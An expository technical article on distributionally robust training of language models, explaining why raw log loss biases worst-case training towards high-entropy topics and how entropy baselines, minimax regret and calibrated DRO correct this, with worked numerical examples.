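# Distributionally robust training on log losses: why raw losses mislead it, and how difficulty baselines correct it

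## Worst-case training and log loss: the concepts needed

Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) is a family of methods for training a statistical model when nobody knows exactly what data it will be used on. Ordinary training minimises the average error on the training data. With DRO, the researcher specifies a set of distributions that the future data might follow and minimises the error under the worst of them. The idea comes from statistics, operations research and control theory, and machine-learning researchers now apply it to images, speech and text.

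An experiment with language models, which assign a probability to each possible next word, shows why one might want this. In *Distributionally Robust Language Modeling*, Oren, Sagawa and colleagues (2019) trained a model on Yelp customer reviews. It reached a perplexity of 32 on other reviews (perplexity measures prediction error, so lower is better). When they trained a model on a mixture of 10% reviews and 90% newswire sentences, the perplexity on reviews rose to 43. In ordinary training, a small improvement on news outweighs a fairly large decline on reviews when nine-tenths of the corpus is news.

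A developer who knows that a model will be used on reviews can avoid the damage by training it further on reviews. But this requires knowing each use in advance and training a separate model for it. Oren and colleagues wanted a single model that would do well on reviews, news or any mixture of the two.

### Four quantities, measured in bits

Log loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what occurred. With base-2 logarithms, the unit is the bit (Shannon, 1948, *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*). If the model gave the next word a probability of 1/8, the loss on that word is 3 bits; if it gave 1/2, the loss is 1 bit. The probability of a sentence is the product of the probabilities of its words, each given the words before it, so the log loss of the sentence is the sum of the log losses of its words. Many authors use natural logarithms by default (e.g. Jurafsky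 and Martin, 2026, *N-gram Language Models*), which changes only the scale, with one natural unit equal to about 1.44 bits.

Perplexity is 2 raised to the average log loss per word. An average of 5 bits per word gives a perplexity of 32, the same as guessing among 32 equally likely words. In the Yelp case, perplexity rose from 32 to 43, so the average log loss rose from 5 bits per word to about 5.43. Perplexities are comparable only between models with the same vocabulary, so Oren and colleagues used one vocabulary for all their models.

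Entropy measures how unpredictable a source is in itself. For outcomes with probabilities $p_1, p_2, \dots$ Shannon defined it as

$$H(p) = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i .$$

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a coin that lands heads 90% of the time has an entropy of 0.47 bits. Entropy is also the lowest average log loss any model can reach on data from the source, and a model reaches it only by giving every outcome its true probability.

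The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, is the amount by which a model misses that floor. Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Kullback–Leibler information* has the general formula as an integral; for a list of outcomes with true probabilities $p_i$ and model probabilities $q_i$ it is

$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_i p_i \log_2 \frac{p_i}{q_i} .$$

If a model assigns a 50% probability to heads for the coin that lands heads 90% of the time, its average log loss is 1 bit per toss. Of this, 0.47 bits is the entropy of the coin and the remaining 0.53 bits is the KL divergence. For any source and any model, average log loss equals entropy plus KL divergence. Swapping the two distributions changes the divergence. If the coin is fair and the model assigns a 90% probability to heads, the divergence is 0.74 bits.

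### Average loss and worst-case loss

Write $\theta$ for the adjustable parameters of the model, $\ell(x;\theta)$ for its loss on an example $x$, and $\mathbb{E}$ for an average. The two kinds of training are then

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{average-loss training:}\quad & \min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim P_{\text{train}}}\big[\ell(x;\theta)\big] \\
\text{DRO:}\quad & \min_\theta \; \max_{Q \in \mathcal{Q}} \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim Q}\big[\ell(x;\theta)\big]
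\end{aligned}
$$

For a language model with log loss, the first line is maximum likelihood, the standard way to train one. The second line adds an inner maximum over $\mathcal{Q}$, the uncertainty set, which contains the test distributions the method protects against. We can read the formula as a game in which the trainer picks the parameters, and an adversary who sees them picks the distribution in the set that makes the loss highest.

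The survey *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann, 2024) calls the same object an "ambiguity set". It traces the approach to Herbert Scarf's 1958 study of a newsvendor who must decide how much to stock and knows only the mean and variance of demand. Scarf's set contained every demand distribution with that mean and variance.

The effect of DRO depends heavily on which distributions are in the set. If the set holds only the training distribution, DRO is the same as average-loss training. If it holds every distribution over the training sentences, including those that put all their probability on one sentence, the adversary will always pick the sentence with the highest loss, and training will focus on reducing that loss. Useful sets lie between these extremes. DRO guarantees that the loss on the real test distribution will not exceed the worst-case loss it minimised,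 but only if that distribution is in the set.

The Yelp case suggests a natural set. Reviews made up a tenth of the training corpus, and then they made up all of the test. Researchers call this a subpopulation shift: the test distribution is one part of the training distribution, so that

$$p_{\text{train}} = \alpha\, p_{\text{test}} + (1-\alpha)\, p_{\text{other}},$$

with $\alpha = 0.1$ for the reviews. The overlap is between distributions, and no test sentence need appear in the training data. The formula also puts a figure on the harm. A model that matched the mixture perfectly would give each review at least a tenth of the probability that a perfect model of reviews alone would give it, so the mixing could add at most $\log_2 10$, or 3.3 bits, to the loss on a sentence. A real model with limited capacity may do worse than that.

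### Conditional value at risk, over sentences and over topics

Conditional value at risk (CVaR), a measure borrowed from finance, is the average loss over the worst fraction $\alpha$ of the data. As a DRO problem, it lets the adversary choose any distribution $p$ over sentences that satisfies

$$\alpha\, p(x) \le p_{\text{train}}(x) \quad \text{for every sentence } x .$$

Dividing the constraint by $\alpha$ shows that the adversary can make a sentence at most $1/\alpha$ times as frequent as it was in training. Suppose a corpus has ten equally frequent sentences and $\alpha = 0.2$. The adversary can raise each sentence's frequency from 0.1 to at most 0.5, so it gives 0.5 to each of the two sentences with the highest losses, and CVaR is the average of those two losses. At $\alpha = 1$, the adversary cannot change the frequencies, so CVaR is the ordinary average loss. As $\alpha$ shrinks towards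 zero, CVaR approaches the largest loss in the data.

Duchi and Namkoong (2018), in *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization*, describe CVaR as the expected loss of the worst subpopulation of size $\alpha$, and work out its effect in a simple estimation problem. Several populations have different means but the same noise around them, and the task is to choose one number (or vector) close to all the data. At $\alpha = 1$ the best choice is the average of the means weighted by population size. As $\alpha$ goes to zero, it moves to the centre of the smallest ball that contains all the means. With nine-tenths of the data centred on 0 and a tenth centred on 10, the best choice moves from 1 to 5, where the two populations count equally despite their different sizes.

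The estimator does this without group labels, which is the main attraction of computing CVaR over individual examples. *DORO* (2021) gives the corresponding bound. If $\alpha$ is the share of the smallest group, the CVaR of the whole data set is at least as high as the loss of the worst group, so reducing CVaR lowers an upper bound on that loss.

For text, though, this set gives the adversary too much freedom. Oren and colleagues illustrate this with a toy corpus of six sentences, two from reviews and four from news, one of which is ungrammatical and very rare. At a low enough $\alpha$, CVaR over sentences leads to a model that gives all six the same probability, including the ungrammatical one. Real corpora also contain garbled sentences, which tend to have the highest losses, so the adversary can build a test distribution from them that no user would ever supply. *Evaluating Robustness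 to Dataset Shift via Parametric Robustness Sets* (2022) makes the more general objection that even an $\alpha$ that sounds modest, such as a subpopulation of 20%, can correspond to an entirely implausible shift.

The remedy of Oren and colleagues was to let the adversary choose among topics instead of sentences. Each sentence $x$ belongs to a topic $z$, and the constraint becomes

$$\alpha\, p(z) \le p_{\text{train}}(z) \quad \text{for every topic } z,$$

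while the mix of sentences inside each topic stays as it was. The adversary can now ask for more news or more reviews, but it has to take the ordinary sentences of a topic along with the bad ones.

The adversary's best move is to go through the topics from highest loss to lowest, giving each its maximum weight, $p_{\text{train}}(z)/\alpha$, until the weights total 1. Here is the calculation for three topics with $\alpha = 0.2$, adapted from an example by Oren and colleagues, with the training shares changed to sum to 1.

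| Topic | Average loss | Training share | Maximum weight (share / 0.2) | Weight given | Weight / share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| B | 30 | 0.7 | 3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 60 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 5 |

Topic C has the highest loss, so it gets its maximum weight of 0.5. Topic A has the next highest loss and could get a weight of up to 1, but only 0.5 is left, so topic B gets none. The worst-case loss is $0.5 \times 60 + 0.5 \times 40 = 50$, against an ordinary average of 35. The last column gives the factor by which training scales each update of the model. Sentences from C count five times as much as in ordinary training, and those from B, which make up 70% of the corpus, do not count at all. Oren and colleagues softened this in practice by keeping the factor from falling below 0.1.

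The same capped maximum appears in *CVaR anchor regression protects against rare shifts* (2026), for data from a finite number of environments.

### Group DRO and its weights

In the table, lowering $\alpha$ to 0.1 would raise the maximum weight of topic C to 1, and the adversary would put everything on C. Group DRO allows this from the outset. Its groups are known parts of the data, such as topics, languages or hospitals, and its uncertainty set contains every mixture of them, whatever their shares in training. Since a weighted average can never exceed its largest term, the worst mixture is always a single group, and the objective reduces to

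$$\min_\theta \; \max_g \; L_g(\theta),$$

where $L_g(\theta)$ is the average loss on group $g$. There are also objectives in between. *Near-Optimal Algorithms for Group Distributionally Robust Optimization and Beyond* (2022) includes one that averages the $k$ largest group losses. With $m$ groups of equal size, this is CVaR over groups at $\alpha = k/m$.

Training on whichever group is worst at the moment can be unstable, because the worst group may change from one step to the next. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, therefore keep a weight $q_g$ for every group and change the weights gradually. Their algorithm, which the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) prints in full, draws a group at random and then an example from it. It multiplies the weight of the group by the exponential of the loss times a step size,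 rescales all the weights to sum to 1, and updates the model by a gradient step in proportion to the new weight. When every group has a measured loss, the rule for the weights is

$$q_g \leftarrow \frac{q_g \exp(\eta L_g)}{\sum_h q_h \exp(\eta L_h)}, \qquad \text{or in short} \quad q_g \propto q_g \exp(\eta L_g),$$

where $\eta$ is the step size. For convex losses Sagawa and colleagues proved that the procedure approaches the best worst-group loss at a rate of $1/\sqrt{T}$ after $T$ steps, and it added less than 5% to the running time of ordinary training. Methods of this type remain in use: *Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty* (2025) updates its weights by mirror ascent, the family to which the rule belongs.

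Because the rule multiplies, its effects compound. The ratio between the weights of two groups $a$ and $b$ after $T$ updates is their starting ratio times

$$\exp\Big(\eta \sum_{t=1}^{T} \big(L_a^{(t)} - L_b^{(t)}\big)\Big),$$

so it depends on the whole accumulated gap between their losses. Let two groups start with equal weights, let their losses stay at 3 and 2, and let $\eta = 0.1$. After 10 updates the group with the higher loss has 73% of the weight, and after 50 it has more than 99%. The same would happen if both losses were falling steadily, as long as the gap between them stayed at 1.

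Normally, putting more weight on the group with the highest loss brings that loss down until another group becomes the worst, and the weight moves there. But if one group's loss stays highest whatever the model does, its weight keeps growing. *CTC-DRO* (Bartelds, Nandi and colleagues, 2025) describes this problem in speech recognition, where a language whose recordings always have the highest loss eventually takes all the weight from the others.

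Sagawa and colleagues had good results with group DRO on images. One of their data sets has 4,795 training photographs of waterbirds and landbirds on backgrounds of water or land, with only 56 waterbirds on land. After tuning, average-loss training correctly classified 63.7% of the test images in its worst group, and group DRO 91.4%, though average accuracy fell from 97.0% to 93.5%. Giving small groups a larger fixed weight does not always have this effect. On a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, worst-group accuracy was 64.8% with weights based on group size, 66.4% with average-loss training and 77.7% with group DRO. It therefore matters that the weights respond to the losses, and what those losses measure.

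Sagawa and colleagues had already adjusted that measure, but only for group size. Small groups are easier to overfit, so their training losses are lower than their test losses will be. To compensate, the researchers added $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's loss before finding the worst, where $n_g$ is the number of examples in the group and $C$ is a constant to tune. With strong regularisation, this raised worst-group accuracy on the bird photographs from 84.6% to 90.5%. Their unregularised networks could fit the training images of every group almost perfectly, so no group had a loss that was bound to stay high. A language model, however, always has some loss left, and more on some topics than on others.

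All these methods find the worst group by comparing one number per group, which for text is usually the raw log loss. Should they compare the whole loss, or only the part that a better model could still remove?

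## Why raw log loss steers the worst case towards hard text

The whole loss of a topic and the part that a better model could remove differ by the topic's entropy. Let $p_z$ be the distribution of sentences in topic $z$, $H_z$ its entropy, and $p_\theta$ the model. As with the coins, the average log loss is entropy plus KL divergence:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_z}\big[-\log_2 p_\theta(x)\big] = H_z + \mathrm{KL}(p_z \,\|\, p_\theta).$$

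The first term is the topic's irreducible loss, provided the model can represent any distribution. The second term is the excess loss, and it is the only one that depends on the model.

In average-loss training the entropy term makes no difference, because the topics have fixed shares of the corpus and their entropies add the same amount to the average whatever the model. Oren and colleagues point out that the term does matter under a maximum over topics, because the entropy then depends on which topic the adversary picks. Suppose news has an entropy of 60 bits per sentence and the model's loss is 1 bit above that, while reviews have an entropy of 40 bits and the model's loss is 8 bits above that. The raw losses are 61 and 48, so the adversary picks news, even though a better model could save only 1 bit on news and 8 on reviews. Subtracting a baseline, an estimate of each topic's entropy,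 would make the adversary pick reviews. It would change how much each topic counts, but not the direction in which any sentence moves the parameters.

The entropy also affects the multiplicative weights of group DRO. The relative weight of two topics $a$ and $b$ depends on the accumulated gap between their losses, and $T$ updates add $T(H_a - H_b)$ to that gap even if the model fits both topics perfectly. Once the model fits topic $a$ perfectly, the gradient on that topic is zero on average, so further updates on it don't improve the model.

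The argument also applies to data other than text. In *Robust Tabular Foundation Models*, Peroni, Le and Sheinin (2025) trained a model to predict labels in tables. The training tables were synthetic, and an adversary chose how to generate them. They noticed that an adversary maximising the raw loss could settle on tables that are hard for any model. For instance, if the labels were fair coin tosses, no model could get below 1 bit per label. Their adversary therefore maximises the loss minus the entropy of the label given the other columns. In practice, they use an estimate of this entropy.

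### Freak sentences and hard topics

Raw log loss can mislead DRO in two ways, and they need different remedies.

If the adversary can choose individual sentences, it will choose rare or ungrammatical ones. The largest loss, $-\log_2 p_\theta(x)$, over $n$ sentences is lowest when the model gives each a probability of $1/n$, since raising one sentence above $1/n$ means lowering another below it. This is why CVaR over sentences led to equal probabilities in the six-sentence corpus of Oren and colleagues. Every sentence then has a loss of $\log_2 6$, or 2.58 bits, whether common, rare or ungrammatical.

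A weaker adversary has the same effect. *An Axiomatic Analysis of Distributionally Robust Optimization with q-Norm Ambiguity Sets* (Izunaga, Kurihara and colleagues, 2025) estimates the probabilities of a few categories from their observed frequencies, which an adversary can move by a limited distance. In one example, the observed frequencies are 0, 0.15, 0.15, 0.30 and 0.40, and the limit is a Euclidean distance of 0.2. The worst-case estimates are 0.134, 0.179, 0.179, 0.233 and 0.274, so a category that never occurred gets 13% of the probability.

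In another example, the frequencies run from 0.1 to 0.4, and the four estimates approach 0.25 as the permitted distance grows. The uniform distribution lies about 0.224 from those frequencies, so at any larger distance the estimate is exactly uniform, regardless of the data. Izunaga and colleagues also show that their problem is equivalent to minimising the ordinary log loss plus a penalty that grows as the categories' losses move away from a common value. They present the method as a good way to estimate probabilities from small samples, where an outcome that has not yet occurred may still occur. It suits a handful of categories better than language, because most possible strings of words are not sentences.

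Subtracting the entropy does not stop the adversary from choosing a freak sentence. A distribution that puts all its probability on one sentence has zero entropy, so its KL divergence from the model equals the raw loss on that sentence, and the adversary makes the same choice as before. A smaller uncertainty set, such as the mixtures of topics, prevents this. The adversary will still put more weight on topics with high entropy, though, and correcting that requires a different loss.

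*RAD-TFM* (Peroni, Le and Sheinin, 2026) combines both remedies. Its adversary maximises the estimated excess loss, so it does not favour tables that no model could predict. A limit on the adversary's KL divergence from a reference distribution, fitted to real tables from a domain such as engineering, keeps out unrealistic tables.

### A worked example with reviews and news

Suppose the topics share no sentences and the model can represent any distribution. Let $w_z$ be the total probability the model gives to the sentences of topic $z$. Within the topic, the model does best by reproducing the true proportions, so $p_\theta(x) = w_z\, p_z(x)$. The KL divergence is then $-\log_2 w_z$, and the raw loss is $H_z - \log_2 w_z$.

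Group DRO on the raw loss minimises the largest of these raw losses. At the minimum they are all equal, since otherwise the model could take a little probability from a topic with a lower loss and give it to the topic with the highest. If $c$ is the common value, then $w_z = 2^{H_z - c}$, and because the weights sum to 1,

$$w_z = \frac{2^{H_z}}{\sum_y 2^{H_y}}.$$

The quantity $2^{H_z}$ is the effective number of different sentences in the topic, which equals the actual number when all the sentences are equally likely. So DRO on the raw loss divides the model's probability among topics according to how varied they are.

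With the excess loss, worst-case training equalises $-\log_2 w_z$ across topics, so every topic gets the same weight. Average-loss training instead gives each topic a weight equal to its share of the corpus.

Suppose a corpus is 10% reviews and 90% news. Each review is one of two equally likely texts (1 bit of entropy), and each news sentence is one of four equally likely sentences (2 bits).

| What training minimises | Model probability, reviews / news | Raw loss in bits, reviews / news | Excess loss in bits, reviews / news |
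|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss | 0.10 / 0.90 | 4.32 / 2.15 | 3.32 / 0.15 |
| Largest raw loss | 0.33 / 0.67 | 2.58 / 2.58 | 1.58 / 0.58 |
| Largest excess loss | 0.50 / 0.50 | 2.00 / 3.00 | 1.00 / 1.00 |

In this case DRO on the raw loss still helps the reviews, raising their share from 0.1 to a third. Topic CVaR, the method of Oren and colleagues, would give the same results at $\alpha = 0.1$, because its caps then let either topic receive all the weight.

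The benefit disappears as the entropy gap grows. If news has $\Delta$ bits more entropy than reviews, DRO on the raw loss gives reviews a probability of $1/(1 + 2^{\Delta})$. Once $\Delta$ exceeds $\log_2 9$, or about 3.17 bits, this is less than the 0.1 that average-loss training gives them. DRO still minimizes the largest raw loss, but it leaves the rare topic it was supposed to protect worse off than average-loss training does. At a gap of 10 bits, the probability of reviews is 1/1025 and their excess loss is 10 bits instead of 3.3, while the excess loss on news falls from 0.15 bits to 0.001.

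In the table, minimising the largest raw loss gives each of the six sentences a probability of 1/6, exactly as an adversary over sentences would. The two adversaries give different results if one sentence is very rare. Suppose three of the four news sentences each have a probability of 0.33 within the topic, and the fourth is ungrammatical and has a probability of 0.01. An adversary over sentences still pushes the model towards 1/6 for all six. An adversary over topics leaves the proportions within the news unchanged, so the model gives the ungrammatical sentence only 0.6% and the two reviews together 39%.

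### Sentence length

A gap of 3.17 bits is small for real text. Entropy, like log loss, adds up over the words of a sentence, so at 5 bits per word a single extra word creates a larger gap. If reviews have 12 words and news sentences 25, the gap is 65 bits, and minimising the largest raw loss would leave the reviews with a share of about $2^{-65}$. Oren and colleagues report that CVaR with log loss made their models concentrate almost entirely on difficult topics, such as long news stories.

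Dividing each loss by the number of words removes the gap if the topics are equally unpredictable per word, but it doesn't remove a difference in entropy per word. If sentences in both topics have 20 words, a difference of 0.2 bits per word adds up to 4 bits per sentence. The reviews would then get 1/17 of the probability, or 6%, whether training compared totals or averages per word.

### Maximum entropy and universal coding

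Both solutions in the example are special cases of older theorems. Grünwald and Dawid (2004), in *Game theory, maximum entropy, minimum discrepancy and robust Bayesian decision theory*, describe a game in which Nature picks a distribution $P$ from a set $\Gamma$, and a Decision Maker, who does not know which, picks a distribution $q$ and suffers the log loss. If $\Gamma$ is closed and convex (so that it contains every mixture of its members), then under very general conditions

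$$\min_q \max_{P \in \Gamma} \mathbb{E}_P[-\log_2 q(X)] = \max_{P \in \Gamma} H(P),$$

and the best $q$ is the distribution in $\Gamma$ with the highest entropy. They trace this result back at least to Flemming Topsøe in 1979, and extend it to other loss functions.

The set of all mixtures of given topics is closed and convex. It follows that group DRO on the raw log loss, with an unrestricted model, fits the least predictable mixture of topics. For topics that share no sentences, a mixture with weights $q_z$ has the entropy

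$$-\sum_z q_z \log_2 q_z + \sum_z q_z H_z,$$

which is highest at $q_z \propto 2^{H_z}$, the weights found above. The theorem also accounts for a result of Izunaga and colleagues. They let the adversary change each of the frequencies 0, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 by at most 0.2, and their solver returned 0.20, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.30. No other distribution within those limits has as high an entropy.

When topics overlap, a topic with low entropy may get no weight at all. Suppose each news item is one of four sentences, with probabilities 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, and every weather notice is the first of those sentences. News has a higher entropy than any mixture of the two topics, so the model that minimises the largest raw loss is the news model. Minimising the largest KL divergence would instead give the notices about 60% of the mixture.

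The corresponding theorem for the KL divergence comes from universal coding, the design of compression methods for data from an unknown source. A code based on the distribution $q$ uses about $-\log_2 q(x)$ bits for the text $x$. On average this exceeds the entropy of the source by the KL divergence, which coding theorists call redundancy. The theorem, which *Minimax Filtering via Relations between Information and Estimation* (2013) credits to Robert Gallager, is

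$$\min_q \max_z \mathrm{KL}(p_z \,\|\, q) = \max_w I(Z; X).$$

Here $Z$ is a topic drawn with weights $w$, $X$ is a text from that topic, and the mutual information $I(Z;X)$ is the average number of bits a text reveals about its topic. The right-hand side is the capacity of an imaginary communication channel with topics as input and texts as output, so the result is called the redundancy-capacity theorem. *A General Minimax Result for Relative Entropy* (1996) extends it to very general sets of distributions.

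If the topic is clear from every sentence, the mutual information is the entropy of the weights, which is highest when they are equal. With $m$ topics, the excess loss on each is then $\log_2 m$ bits, which is why both topics have 1 bit in the last row of the table. In their survey *Universal Prediction*, Merhav and Feder (1998) also conclude that the best mixture is essentially uniform for any finite set of sources that are easy to tell apart. If the sources are hard to tell apart, the capacity is lower.

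Grünwald and Dawid connect the raw-loss and excess-loss games. For any fixed topic weights, the same model is best in both, so the solutions differ only because the worst-case weights differ.

### When the effect is small

Both theorems let the Decision Maker choose any distribution. For a model with that freedom, giving a topic only a small share of the probability adds little to the loss on its long texts. A mixture of topics predicts the next word by averaging its topics' predictions, with weights that change as the text goes on. As Merhav and Feder explain, a source that predicted the past well gains weight exponentially. Suppose reviews start with a weight of 0.1, news has the rest, and each word of a review is typically twice as probable under the review distribution as under the news distribution. After ten words the odds are 1024 to 9 in favour of reviews, and the mixture predicts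 almost as well as a pure review model.

The penalty of $-\log_2 0.1$, or 3.3 bits, therefore applies once per document, not at every word. Over 1,000 words, it adds 0.003 bits per word. Merhav and Feder give an extreme case in which one source produces only zeros and another only ones. The KL divergence between them is infinite, yet an equal mixture has a total penalty of only 1 bit on either.

An ideal model would also gain little from neglecting reviews. Even where the exact minimum gives them a share of $2^{-65}$, equal shares would raise the loss on a news sentence by only 1 bit. The formula $w_z \propto 2^{H_z}$ correctly solves the idealised problem, but because the gain is so small, it is not a reliable forecast of what a large network will do.

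Limited capacity and training time probably matter more in practice. To see the effect of capacity, treat the example's six sentences as six words, and suppose the model has no memory, so it predicts every word from the same six probabilities. If reviews have a share of a third, a 100-word review then has an excess loss of 158 bits. A model that could recognise the topic would have an excess loss of 1.58 bits. The excess loss of real models lies somewhere between the two.

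The Yelp experiment suggests that limits on the model or its training matter. Adding newswire to the training corpus raised the loss on reviews by 0.43 bits per word. The mixing itself can explain only 3.3 bits per sentence, and at that rate an eight-word sentence already exceeds it. Unless the review sentences were very short, some of the increase came from limits on the model or its training. The topic DRO selects then matters a great deal, because updates on news that the model already predicts as well as it can take the place of updates on reviews.

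If all topics have the same entropy, baselining subtracts the same number from every loss, so it doesn't change their order. When entropies differ, the raw loss can still select the right topic if the highest-entropy topic is also the one on which the model has the most left to learn.

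## Theorems on excess loss, and the case for keeping raw loss

Squared loss has the same weakness as log loss. If a model predicts $h(x)$ for an outcome $y$, its average squared loss on a group is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(h(x)-y)^2\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[(h(x)-h_0(x))^2\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{var}(y \mid x)\big],$$

where $h_0(x)$ is the true average outcome for the input $x$. The second term is noise, the counterpart of entropy in log loss. Hastings, Jung and colleagues (2024), in *Taking a Moment for Distributional Robustness*, point out that a group with a lot of it can dominate worst-case training.

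Statisticians faced the choice between raw and excess loss long before machine learning. Abraham Wald's minimax rule is to choose the action whose largest possible loss is smallest. Leonard Savage's rule first subtracts a baseline from each loss, the lowest loss that any available action would have had in the same circumstances, and then minimizes the largest difference, called the regret or excess loss. *Minimax Regret Learning for Data with Heterogeneous Sub-populations* (Mo, Tang and colleagues, 2024) traces Savage's rule to a 1951 article. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) warns that people sometimes confuse the two rules, which agree only in special cases, such as when the baselines are equal.

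### Minimax regret optimisation

Agarwal and Zhang (2022), in *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift*, applied Savage's rule to the training of models. Their objective is

$$\min_{f \in \mathcal{F}} \; \max_{P \in \mathcal{P}} \; \Big[ R_P(f) - \min_{f' \in \mathcal{F}} R_P(f') \Big],$$

where $R_P(f)$ is the average loss of the model $f$ on the distribution $P$. The baseline is the lowest loss that the family $\mathcal{F}$ can reach on $P$. If the family is too simple for the data, say straight lines for a curved relationship, the baseline includes the resulting error as well as the noise.

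The first result is a counterexample to DRO. One source always produces 0.1, and the other is a fair coin that produces 0 or 1. The task is to choose either 0.3 or 0.6 as a single estimate of both means, under squared loss. The true means are 0.1 and 0.5, so 0.3 is off by 0.2 on both, while 0.6 is off by 0.5 on the first and 0.1 on the second. On the coin, the estimate 0.3 has an expected loss of $\tfrac12 (0.3)^2 + \tfrac12 (0.7)^2 = 0.29$. The other losses are calculated the same way.

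| Estimate | Raw loss, constant / coin | Largest raw loss | Excess loss, constant / coin | Largest excess loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.04 / 0.29 | 0.29 | 0 / 0.03 | 0.03 |
| 0.6 | 0.25 / 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.21 / 0 | 0.21 |

DRO chooses 0.6, while minimax regret chooses 0.3. Compared with 0.3, choosing 0.6 lowers the loss on the coin by 0.03 but raises the loss on the constant source by 0.21. DRO still chooses 0.6 because no estimate can bring the coin's loss below 0.25, so the coin's loss determines the comparison.

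The contrast remains if we allow any number as the estimate. DRO then chooses 0.5, the best estimate for the coin alone. The loss at 0.5 is 0.25 on the coin and only 0.16 on the constant source, so the constant source does not affect the answer. Minimax regret again gives 0.3, halfway between the means, with an excess loss of 0.04 on each source. Mo and colleagues derive the general condition for linear regression. DRO returns the best model for one group alone if the noise in that group is at least as large as the total loss of this model on any other group. The example meets this condition because the coin's noise is 0.25, which is larger than 0.16.

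In group DRO, the worst mixture of groups is always a single group. Freni, Fries and colleagues (2025), in *Maximum Risk Minimization with Random Forests*, prove that this also holds for excess loss. A single model must fit every group in a mixture, so the best loss on the mixture is at least the average of the best losses on the groups. The excess loss on the mixture therefore cannot exceed the average excess loss on the groups, so a trainer needs one baseline per group and none for the mixtures.

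### What the guarantee requires

The trainer has only a sample of $n$ examples from the training distribution. Suppose the loss lies between 0 and 1 and does not change abruptly with the prediction. Agarwal and Zhang prove that the model $\hat f$ with the smallest worst-case excess loss on the sample then satisfies, with high probability,

$$\max_P \mathrm{Regret}_P(\hat f) \;\le\; \min_f \max_P \mathrm{Regret}_P(f) + O\!\left(\frac{B}{\sqrt n}\right).$$

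Here $B$ is the largest factor by which any test distribution raises an example's frequency above its training frequency. If a tenth of the corpus is reviews and the test distribution may contain only reviews, $B$ is 10. For a given $B$, halving the error term takes four times as much data. The notation omits factors that depend on the size of the model family and the number of test distributions. The full theorem has a sharper error term, whose leading part in the reviews example is of order $\sqrt{10/n}$, the error one would expect from a sample of $n/10$ reviews.

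The first term on the right is the best compromise the model family allows. If every model in the family does badly on some distribution, the guarantee is correspondingly weak.

DRO has a similar guarantee for raw loss. Agarwal and Zhang compare the two guarantees on normal distributions with the same mean and different variances. With minimax regret, the loss on each distribution is at most that distribution's variance plus the error term, while DRO's bound for every distribution is the largest variance plus the error term. Both are upper bounds, and the common mean is optimal under both rules in this case, so DRO may do better than its bound.

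For squared loss and a model family that contains the average of any two of its members, the error term for minimax regret improves to order $B/n$. With 10,000 examples, $1/\sqrt n$ is 0.01 and $1/n$ is 0.0001. Agarwal and Zhang also construct a case under the same conditions in which DRO's worst raw loss cannot approach its optimum faster than about $1/\sqrt n$. The average raw loss of a sample fluctuates with the noise in the outcomes, and much of this noise cancels when one subtracts the best model's loss on the same examples.

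Log loss does not meet the conditions of these theorems, because it grows without limit as the probability a model gives to the actual outcome approaches zero. To apply the theorems to a language model, one would have to keep every probability above some floor and rescale the loss.

The error term also depends on the largest $B$ in the set, even for distributions that closely resemble the training data. Agarwal and Zhang therefore propose a variant that divides the excess loss on each distribution by a number that grows with that distribution's $B$. If a single model is best on all the distributions, each distribution then has its own error term. If no such model exists, the rescaling is hard to reconcile with protecting rare groups, because it allows higher excess loss on them. In the version for squared loss, the divisor is $B$ itself. With 10% reviews and 90% news, the divisors are 10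 and 10/9, so the method allows nine times as much excess loss on reviews as on news.

### Computing the baselines

The algorithm of Agarwal and Zhang uses the multiplicative weights of group DRO, but with the baseline $b_g$ subtracted:

$$q_g \propto q_g \exp\big(\eta\,(L_g - b_g)\big).$$

A group whose loss has reached its baseline no longer gains weight from noise alone. However, the method requires considerable computation. Each baseline requires a separate fit, each round requires a complete fit to the reweighted data, and the suggested number of rounds is about $n^2$, to make the optimisation error as small as the sampling error.

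Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Stochastic Approximation of Minimax Excess Risk Optimization*, replace the complete fits with small updates on random samples. They train one auxiliary model per group alongside the shared model and use each auxiliary model's current loss as its group's baseline. These baselines are too high on average at first, because the auxiliary models are not yet good, but they show that the error shrinks quickly enough for the shared model to converge at a nearly optimal rate. After $t$ rounds with $m$ groups, that rate is of order $\sqrt{(\log m)/t}$, up to logarithmic factors in $t$.

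For squared loss, Hastings and colleagues found a way to avoid the separate baseline fits. An adversary tries to predict the errors of the model from the input, with a function $a(x)$ that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[2\,(y - h(x))\,a(x) - a(x)^2\big].$$

Noise that is unpredictable from $x$ adds nothing to this quantity. If the class of functions $a$ is rich enough, minimising the quantity's largest value over the groups is the same as minimising the largest excess loss. In experiments with neural networks on CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photographs, a simplified version performed about as well as minimax regret and ran faster.

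### Calibrated DRO

Słowik and Bottou (2021), in *Algorithmic Bias and Data Bias*, leave open what one should subtract. Their calibrated DRO problem is

$$\min_w \; \max_P \; \big( C_P(w) - r_P \big),$$

where $C_P(w)$ is the average loss on group $P$ of a model with parameters $w$, and the $r_P$ are calibration constants that the developer sets. Equal constants give ordinary group DRO. Setting each $r_P$ to the lowest loss reachable on $P$ gives minimax regret.

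They prove that choosing constants is closely related to choosing how much of each group to put in the training data. If $w^*$ is a local minimum of the average loss on some mixture of the groups, it is also a local minimum of calibrated DRO with the constants $r_P = C_P(w^*)$. With these constants, every group has a calibrated loss of zero at $w^*$. A nearby model with a lower worst case would have a lower loss on every group, and so a lower average on the mixture, which contradicts the assumption. Average-loss training therefore also solves a worst-case problem, the one whose constants are the losses it ends up with, so worst-case training protects a group only relative to the constants.

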